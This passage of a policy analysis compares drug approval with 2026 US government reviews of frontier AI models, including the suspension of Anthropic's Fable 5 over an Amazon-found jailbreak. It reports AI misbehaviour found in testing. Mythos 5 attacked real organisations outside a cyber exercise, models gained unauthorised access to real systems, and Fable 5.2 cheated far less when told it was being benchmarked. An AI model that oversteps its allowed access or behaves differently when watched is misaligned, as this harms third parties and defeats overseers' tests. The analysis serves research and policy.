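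The EMA's medicines committee has members from every EU country, while the FDA is one national agency. For drugs that both approved, Lau and Seifert found that the EMA's approval came about a month later on average, though this figure is rough because they compared only calendar years. Companies often apply to the FDA first, so the committee may have worked about as fast. It works to deadlines set in law and produces one opinion, which the European Commission turns into a decision. This gives some support to the view that procedure matters more than the number of people who must be heard.

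### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The FDA's 2.5% limit is meaningful only because companies test drugs on patients randomly assigned to the drug or a comparison treatment. Nobody can give a similar figure for a test of whether a model would help someone break into a hospital's computers. If the model helps, the testers have a definite result, but if it doesn't, they may have stopped too soon or used weak tools. A second team with different methods could well find what the first missed, so the close agreement between the FDA and the EMA may understate what a second tester of AI models would add.

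An approved drug is also harder to change than a released AI model. A company that wants to change a drug's formula or sell it for a new disease has to go back to the regulator, whereas a developer can update a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its filters a week after launch. An approval that covers only the tested version is soon out of date, while one that also covers later versions applies to models that nobody has tested. The same flexibility makes some mistakes easier to fix. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours, but it can do neither for copies of published weights.

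Drug patents last 20 years from filing, so a drug that spends ten months in review may still sell under patent protection for a decade. A frontier model may lead its rivals for only a few months, so a month of review takes up a much larger share of its useful life. The same delay can therefore be much more serious for a model than for a drug, depending on what reviewers find in the extra time.

Regulators also learn about drugs more slowly than developers replace models. Cancer drugs with accelerated approval that needed a safety action got their first one after a median of 2.2 years. A developer would probably have retired a model by that age. The drug studies also could not be repeated for AI models, because a handful of companies releasing a few models a year would not produce enough cases to compare hurried approvals with unhurried ones. The FDA approved 1,355 new products between 1980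 and 2022, and researchers still argue about its deadlines because so few drugs leave the market.

Finally, a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can notice the harm and stop prescribing it. The worst harm from an AI model could fall on people who never used it, perhaps in a single attack on a power grid. Accelerated approval works because the FDA can correct a mistake after some patients have been harmed. A reviewer can accept correcting mistakes after release for a model that gives poor medical advice, but not for one that could help someone start an epidemic.

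## What happened when US agencies reviewed models in 2026

The American record of reviewing AI models consists mainly of three that officials held back in June 2026: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. That is a small sample compared with the more than a thousand FDA drug approvals that researchers can study. Reporters and the companies have described the three cases almost hour by hour, but much of the detail comes from unnamed people with an interest in how the story sounds, and their accounts conflict in places. The accounts still give a fair idea of what danger officials had in mind, what the developers fixed and what the two sides bargained over.

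### How 90 days became 30

Bargaining over the text of Executive Order 14409 began before the reviews did. At the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross, began meeting the large AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording and said what they would not accept, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), citing Politico. A source said the draft never went through the interagency process, in which departments comment on each other's proposals. Some departments may therefore have had less chance to object than the companies.

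Politico's sources described three camps. The investor David Sacks wanted light regulation so that the industry could compete with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to give the government an early look at new models voluntarily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos. But Curi's October account put Michael with Sacks among the officials who worried about slowing the companies down. Michael may have changed sides, or one set of sources may be wrong. To apply veto player theory, analysts need to know how strict each player is, but outsiders can't even be sure how these officials rank from least to most strict.

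The draft order would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days before its release to trusted partners. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to him between the evening before and that morning, and that he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Officials had believed that Sacks supported the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, and Musk denied killing it. OpenAI backed the draft. Semafor's sources thought the objectors succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff already agreed with them.

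One industry source who spoke to Axios questioned the Treasury's lead role and wondered whether a 90-day government review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts, found only two notable differences. The limit had fallen from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Commerce Secretary had joined the list of officials to consult. Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the shorter window and the voluntary status, and had pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. But Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive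 Order* (2026) points out that the May draft was already voluntary and contained that clause. Sacks may have won those points earlier, and the last-minute lobbying seems to have changed little except the time limit.

The reported arguments were about China and the burden on companies, and the final figure fell between what the draft allowed and what some companies wanted. The limit therefore looks like the result of bargaining rather than of evidence about how long the tests take. Trump was also the only person involved whose agreement the order legally needed, so the episode shows how one person with a veto changed his mind and provides little evidence about what happens when several must agree.

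Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the NSA Director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Ten days later the government restricted Anthropic, using export controls rather than the order.

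### Anthropic's launch and the calls from Amazon

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive security work, under a programme it calls Project Glasswing. It offered Fable 5 to everyone. When a user asks Fable 5 for something that looks like hacking or dangerous biology, a filter blocks the request and an older model answers instead.

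In the weeks before Fable's release on 9 June, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards by attacking them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had also told officials the planned date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

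Trust was already low, however. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over the customer list for the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later informed it of about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. If so, the NSA wanted to act against Anthropic before anybody had found a weakness in Fable's safeguards.

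Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models, found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

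On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a company source, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called to say the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

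Anthropic and the government disagree about who caused the escalation. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the letter by pausing access or moving to fix the flaw.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Release to selected partners |
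| 12 June | Offline | Offline |
| 26 June | Still offline | Commerce clears more than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Back for approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

One department, with the president's backing, stopped the models in a day, but restarting them took almost three weeks and the agreement of several agencies. Once the letter had made withholding the models the default, each agency whose agreement was needed had something close to a veto.

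### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when the company gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter.

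Anthropic was defending its own product, but its comparison is better evidence than most company statements because Amazon, the government or anyone else with the report could repeat it. If the comparison is right, the suspension was a false refusal, since a customer who lost Fable could get the same help elsewhere.

The government's best reply came from an administration official, who told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. A weak model that answers a forbidden question has few other dangerous abilities to expose. A hole in Fable's safeguards might give access to the full abilities of Mythos, and officials who learn of a small hole can't tell at once how much further it goes. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed none of those abilities and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks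 a wide range of dangerous help. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak. The official's argument is a reason to investigate for a few days, but a weaker reason to keep a model offline for 19.

The agencies may have known more than they disclosed. A US official said the government ran its own tests, and that both the NSA and CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate.

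Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks requests that look harmful. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Reviewers who tighten a filter trade usefulness for safety, as reviewers who refuse a model do, but the trade is spread across thousands of individual requests. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, the fix made Fable less useful and hardly made anyone safer.

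Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's rejection of the first changes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed, or the unnamed official and Anthropic may each be reporting only the part that supports their account.

Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first of these. Officials might have given more weight to how easily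 it could be found, because Amazon had succeeded within two days. The government has good reason to want to help write the standard, since the companies will be judging their own products by it. But any shared scale would have helped the two sides argue more usefully about the jailbreak instead of questioning each other's seriousness.

The episode also shows how redundant reviews can help. Several teams, including government ones, had examined the safeguards before launch, but Amazon, working separately, found a gap they had either missed or thought too minor to matter. Amazon had no sign-off, but as a business partner it had what it needed, which was access to the model and somebody to tell. A second tester can therefore add evidence without having the power to block a release.

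### Who had to agree to the models' return

Anthropic flew engineers to Washington, and by 14 June its senior technical staff were meeting White House officials. Commerce led the technical talks, which also included CAISI, the NSA, the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer. One source told Axios that the government had involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical problem. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, but the agency heads then agreed one at a time.

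Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide it to more than 100 listed US companies and agencies, and to their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Releasing it first makes sense if the risk depends on who uses a model as well as on what it can do. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month, so many, including those abroad, still had to wait. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements later.

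Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had still not formally cleared Fable 5 on 29 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. If every other agency was ready by 26 June, waiting for the Pentagon and the NSA added four days to a 19-day suspension. The rest of the time went to agreeing on what Anthropic should change and repairing relations.

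Some of that repair had nothing to do with the model. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown took a leading part in the talks, and Amodei's hands-off role reduced friction, according to people quoted in Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). A source told Axios that Amodei had never stepped aside. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official complained of Anthropic's poor communication but said that the company's earlier fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models was unrelated. Officials may well settle sooner with a negotiator they find easier to deal with, but that doesn't make the model safer.

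In return, Anthropic promised designated government partners, on the day the controls ended, wider early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on hackers before publication. It also offered dedicated teams to work on priorities shared with the government and a "significant" amount of computing power for official testing and research. Some of these commitments continued arrangements that were almost two years old.

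The early access and the warnings relate directly to the danger. The staff and computing power don't fix anything in Fable and look more like the payments for consent in Buchanan and Yoon's model, though they could help testers who are short of computers. Anthropic may have been happy to offer all of it, but it was also in a weak position. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to list its shares while the government could switch off its best products at any time. Capacity reported that customers were meanwhile moving to rivals, including some cheaper Chinese models.

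### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch. A source told Axios that Altman spoke on 24 June to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the request came from the National Cyber Director and the White House science office.

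OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 companies on 26 June, and the administration approved customers case by case. OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). General release followed on 9 July. Holmberg (2026) writes in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that it came after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives.

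| Model | Time held back | Concern | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 19 days offline | A jailbreak | A new classifier, and promises of closer cooperation |
| Mythos 5 | 14 days offline, then a restricted list | The same jailbreak | A list of approved users |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days in limited preview | "Mythos-like" capability | More government testing, and a list of approved users |

The concern about GPT-5.6 was its general level of ability, which is harder to fix than a jailbreak. Delay can still help. The administration official who set the threshold at Mythos's level said models that capable had to come through the government so that it could make sure its own security was strong enough. On this reasoning, the model need not change, because the purpose is to give hospitals, banks and agencies time to repair their software. The better questions are whether 13 days was enough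 for that and whether 20 well-defended companies were the right ones to start with, rather than whether GPT-5.6 was "safe".

Although OpenAI cooperated, its wait was not much shorter than Anthropic's. Both companies received permission to serve a restricted group on 26 June, and Fable 5 was back on general sale eight days before GPT-5.6. But no OpenAI customer lost a product it had already built into its work, while developers who used Fable found automated jobs frozen halfway. Sparing customers that kind of loss is the best practical argument for reviewing models before launch.

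The two companies negotiated separately, so neither could learn from the other's case what reviewers would accept. OpenAI, for example, couldn't see what Anthropic was discussing with the White House. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had hired too few experts and now ran an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals (PYMNTS). Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the department's speed in handling Anthropic's case, saying that officials had worked diligently "in just two weeks". Two weeks was quick for so many agencies with no agreed procedure, but Anthropic would have lost less time if anyone had settled beforehand which jailbreaks matter.

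### Two readings of "voluntary"

When Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official objected that the government had not approved or cleared anything, because a company doesn't need permission (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The order takes the same position, and other evidence supports it. OpenAI described its limited preview as voluntary, according to Fortune. Officials knew Fable's launch date and let the launch go ahead. No law required either company to submit a model for approval before releasing it.

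Critics such as the Center for American Progress point to what happens when a company refuses. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable on 12 June and received a binding letter by that evening. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House". Lennett quotes Adam Thierer on the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Officials' statements also support the critics. One told Politico in May that the review was optional but that every company had promised to go along with it (TechCentral.ie). Lutnick wanted every relevant office to test and approve GPT-5.6, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody needed to approve it.

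The law doesn't require a sign-off, as the White House says, but the critics are also right that a well-known American company with a Mythos-level model can't safely ignore a request. Their evidence is a single refusal, though, and the government might react differently to another company. Their case would be weaker if a developer released such a model over officials' objections and faced no consequences. Sanders's complaint holds either way, since a capable developer can launch without any review if officials haven't noticed it or if it refuses to take part.

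The ambiguity is convenient for officials, because if GPT-5.6 later helped someone shut down a hospital, the official position would be that no agency had approved it. An informal sign-off lacks the date, signature and usual statement of reasons that come with a formal one, and a company cannot appeal against an informal refusal. The CFIUS agencies, by contrast, have to tell a company in writing when they have cleared its deal.

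### The August framework

The unpublished framework that officials showed companies on 4 August was a chance to replace this improvisation with rules. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access. These precautions address the concern that each extra reviewer gives spies another way to get access.

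"Various administration officials" will carry out the review, rather than a single office or agency. The sources did not describe how those officials settle disagreements, so outsiders can't tell whether the strictest official or a lead official sets the terms. The June cases suggest a mix of the two, since several agencies had to be satisfied and Lutnick signed the letters.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to the release version. The Fable case supports this advice, because the trouble lay in the safeguards, which developers are still strengthening in the last weeks before release. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch. But if a company waits until its model is finished, the review delays the release by the full 30 days. If it submits an early version, it loses less time, but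 the findings apply to a model that differs from the one it releases. A two-stage review, in which testers measure the model's raw abilities early and attack its safeguards at the end, would avoid some of these problems.

Readers could compare later releases such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with June if they knew the day the government received each model, the day each agency finished, and any changes that followed. The companies could publish the dates without revealing anything about a classified test.

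### Whether Britain may test first

In September, the administration asked that US agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute does. The industry source who worried in May about sharing models with allies had anticipated this problem. The two governments had worked on Fable's safeguards during the same weeks before its launch.

If the Americans test for their full 30 days and the British then need two weeks, a developer that waits for both loses 44 days, compared with 30 if they start together. Most developers would probably launch on time and let the British test afterwards, when a warning is less useful. The institute still received a version of Mythos 5.2 before release, so the request hasn't ended its early access.

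Officials may have good reasons for going first. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can reveal weaknesses in American systems to any government that tests it, and the NSA would want to know about them before anyone else. But going first makes the evidence less independent, because the American agencies all answer to one president. The British institute has its own staff and methods and no stake in the US government's disputes with a company, so it is among the testers of American models most likely to catch what the others miss. It has no veto, and sharing the 30 days with it would not take the developer any extra time.

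### Anthropic's delay of its own

The longest delay of the year was the six weeks that Anthropic imposed on itself in November, more than twice the time that Fable 5 had spent offline. A developer that holds back its own model doesn't have to bargain with anyone, knows the model better than outside testers do, and can work on a fix while it waits. Customers don't lose a model they already use, and the developer can end the delay whenever its judgment changes.

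The weakness of that freedom is that only the company sees whether it waited long enough, and a competitor's launch may tempt it to stop early. Anthropic restricted the first Mythos in April without being ordered to, yet in June it refused to withdraw Fable when officials asked. It judged the first danger to be real and the second to be minor, and it may have been right both times. But a developer's caution protects the public only against dangers the developer believes in, so an outside reviewer is most useful when it disagrees with the developer. The June disagreement depended on a fairly simple technical question, whether weaker models could do the same thing, which a neutral tester with Amazon's report could probably have answered in a few days.

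## What a month of review can find and what it costs

Most questions about a new model are harder than the one about Fable 5's jailbreak and take more than a few days to answer. Testers can't answer some of them even in a month. How much another agency's review adds depends on what the agency can find in the time it has.

### How quickly testers find problems

The best public record of government testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, and its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

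If the search used to take ten minutes, a 40-fold rise makes it almost seven hours, which fits easily into a month. Another 40-fold rise would make it about 270 hours, or 33 working days for one tester. That tester would miss a 30-day deadline, but ten testers who could divide the search might finish within a week. As safeguards improve, the number of testers starts to matter more than the number of agencies.

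Testers can also learn something they weren't looking for. In July 2026, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners, AISI ran an exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

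At that rate, ten runs would reveal the behaviour about nine times out of ten. If a model does something dangerous in only 1% of runs, a tester who does 43 runs has a 65% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Extra runs take computing power and staff. If an agency is short of both, a later deadline can't fully make up for the shortage.

Explaining the behaviour took longer than noticing it. AISI reported the incident on 4 August and published its alignment investigation on 23 October, 80 days later. The researchers may not have worked on it the whole time, but a 30-day review leaves little room for such an investigation. Reviewers are more likely to finish the month knowing that a model misbehaves than knowing why, and must then decide whether a quick fix is good enough.

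### Separate tests or one shared set

Five agencies that each did 43 runs of their own would together miss the 1% behaviour only about 12% of the time. If all five read a report on the same 43 runs, they would miss it 65% of the time, the same as one agency alone. A single agency that did 215 runs would also miss it only about 12% of the time, so the same amount of testing is possible with one required signature instead of five.

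The American process appears closer to the shared version, since Trump's order calls for one classified benchmarking process. In the Fable case, the NSA and CAISI both reportedly rejected Anthropic's first changes, but nobody has disclosed whether the agencies ran different tests or read the same results.

Britain concentrates testing in AISI. According to a UK government factsheet, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with AISI. This brings specialist knowledge into the tests without giving each agency a decision of its own. But nobody in the British government is well placed to notice if AISI's methods are wrong.

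Sharing a supplier can also spread an error. In 2026, Anthropic identified four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner had built all the tests involved. If three agencies had bought their tests from that partner, all three could have made the same mistake.

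Those incidents also provide some evidence that a second reviewer helps. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which its staff discovered in August while collecting files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had no veto and didn't find the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic's staff might not have noticed the missing transcripts if they hadn't been preparing files for an outsider.

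### Models that recognise a test

Agencies with separate staff and tests will still make the same mistake if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether the suspicion matters. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores how far awareness of a test shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to count, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post.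 Its main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether to trust the test results more or less.

One small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measured the size of the effect by giving Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author spent only a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and reports the comparison for a single task. If the effect is general, every agency whose test is easy to recognise could see only about a fifth of the cheating that happens elsewhere.

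Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes a recreation of the exercise in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the scene is simulated. That seems right, because a model that reaches this conclusion too easily in a test could also reach it on a real network.

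Companies and testers both acknowledge the problem. METR (2026) raised it in March, when its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was over how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that let people oversee a model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

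Adding another agency with its own benchmark would do little about this. Evidence from outside testing, such as records of what a model did for its first customers during a limited preview, might do more. The developer holds most of those records, so the government would gain more from access to them than from another sign-off.

### What METR could and couldn't check

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the clearest public example of an outsider checking a developer's safety case. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much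 harm. They put less weight on the safeguards and the training. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers and the company thus reached the same answer with different amounts of confidence, a difference visible only in their reasons. If METR had held a sign-off, it might simply have approved. A government that records each agency's vote without its reasons would lose the most useful part of such a review. METR's reason was also the model's limited ability, so it applies only until the next model.

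METR described this review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it but made no redactions. METR got extensive non-public data for a second review, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

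Readers can't follow most of the reasoning behind that view because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate worry. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason for more than one qualified team to examine it. A second agency that received only the public version could do little but trust the first.

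The second review also appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July date of the models it covered. METR spent some of that time waiting for Anthropic to finish its own report. Still, a government that wanted to review every new model in the same depth would have to start well before the company was ready to launch.

### Who would do the testing

The American testing centre, now called CAISI, has about an eighth of AISI's budget, so four American agencies with testing teams of its size would together cost half as much as AISI. Splitting the money four ways might produce more approvals, but none of the teams could do 300 runs of a long cyber exercise as easily as AISI.

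The centre has also lacked stable leadership. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer would prefer a capable tester.

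CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August. This weakens the argument for redundancy, because only officials and the developer can now repeat a test and find an error in it. While the reports were public, a university team or the British institute could do so too. Without the reports, the public can't tell what the centre found in any model before its release, or how many days it needed.

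The centre's staff reportedly answer to a White House office. If officials there see the results first, they could also influence which ones the other agencies get. An agency that runs its own tests instead of relying on CAISSI's summary is protected against this.

CISA is in no better position to add independent evidence. Besides the staff cuts, the Brennan Center noted in June that the agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The White House also proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The NSA avoided deep cuts but lost much of its leadership in a political purge in 2025. A depleted agency can still sign off on a release, but it may take longer because fewer people can read the file.

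### What 30 days of delay costs

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 110 days. At that rate, they grow about 21% in 30 days (2^(30/110) ≈ 1.21). If the best model today has a time horizon of 27 hours, the best model a month later should have one of about 33 hours.

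The 21% loss doesn't compound. If every model goes out 30 days late, customers are always a month behind, but the doubling continues as long as developers keep working on the next model during the review. The figure also covers only one kind of ability, and a task that is 21% longer isn't necessarily worth 21% more. But developers now make more progress in a month than they used to. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

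Open-weight models limit how much delay a government can usefully impose, because anyone can run them without a filter or an account. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap is wider in hacking, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

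The table compares several delays with these leads, taking 6.5 months for cyber.

| Delay | Progress in that time | Share of the overall lead | Share of the cyber lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6's limited preview) | 9% | 14% | 7% |
| 30 days (the limit in the order) | 21% | 33% | 15% |
| 44 days (30 American, then 14 British) | 32% | 48% | 22% |
| 90 days (the limit in the May draft) | 77% | 99% | 45% |

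A 90-day review could have used up almost the whole overall lead, so the industry's objection to it had some merit, though nobody seems to have made this calculation in public. A 30-day review uses up only a third of that lead, which is still a substantial commercial loss. It uses up about a seventh of the lead in cyber, the ability the American review is meant to measure.

The loss is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows. Companies may have reviewed the latest closed models before releasing them, in which case the three-month gap already includes some delay. Delaying a closed model would also delay developers who distill it to build open models, since they can't start until it is released. The table is most accurate for an open developer that relies entirely on its own research.

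The August framework leaves out open models, so their developers don't have to wait for anyone. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, such as adding their makers to the Entity List, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Those measures could discourage American companies from using a model but would do little to stop a hacker who had already downloaded it.

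### What the time is worth to defenders

A delay gives defenders time to repair their software, and how much they can repair depends on their speed. Suppose fixes are available from the first day and organisations repair half of the still-vulnerable systems in each period of a given length. The table shows the share still vulnerable after head starts of various lengths.

| Head start | Half repaired every 15 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
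|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 55% | 74% | 90% |
| 30 days | 25% | 50% | 79% |
| 60 days | 6% | 25% | 63% |
| 200 days | under 1% | 1% | 21% |

The last row is roughly when an open-weight model will match today's best closed models at hacking. Fast organisations, perhaps large banks, gain a lot from a month of review and are nearly safe by the time that unfiltered model arrives. Slow ones, perhaps hospitals with old equipment, gain little, and a fifth of their systems are still open to attack. Money and technicians to install the fixes would help slow organisations more than another 30 days of review.

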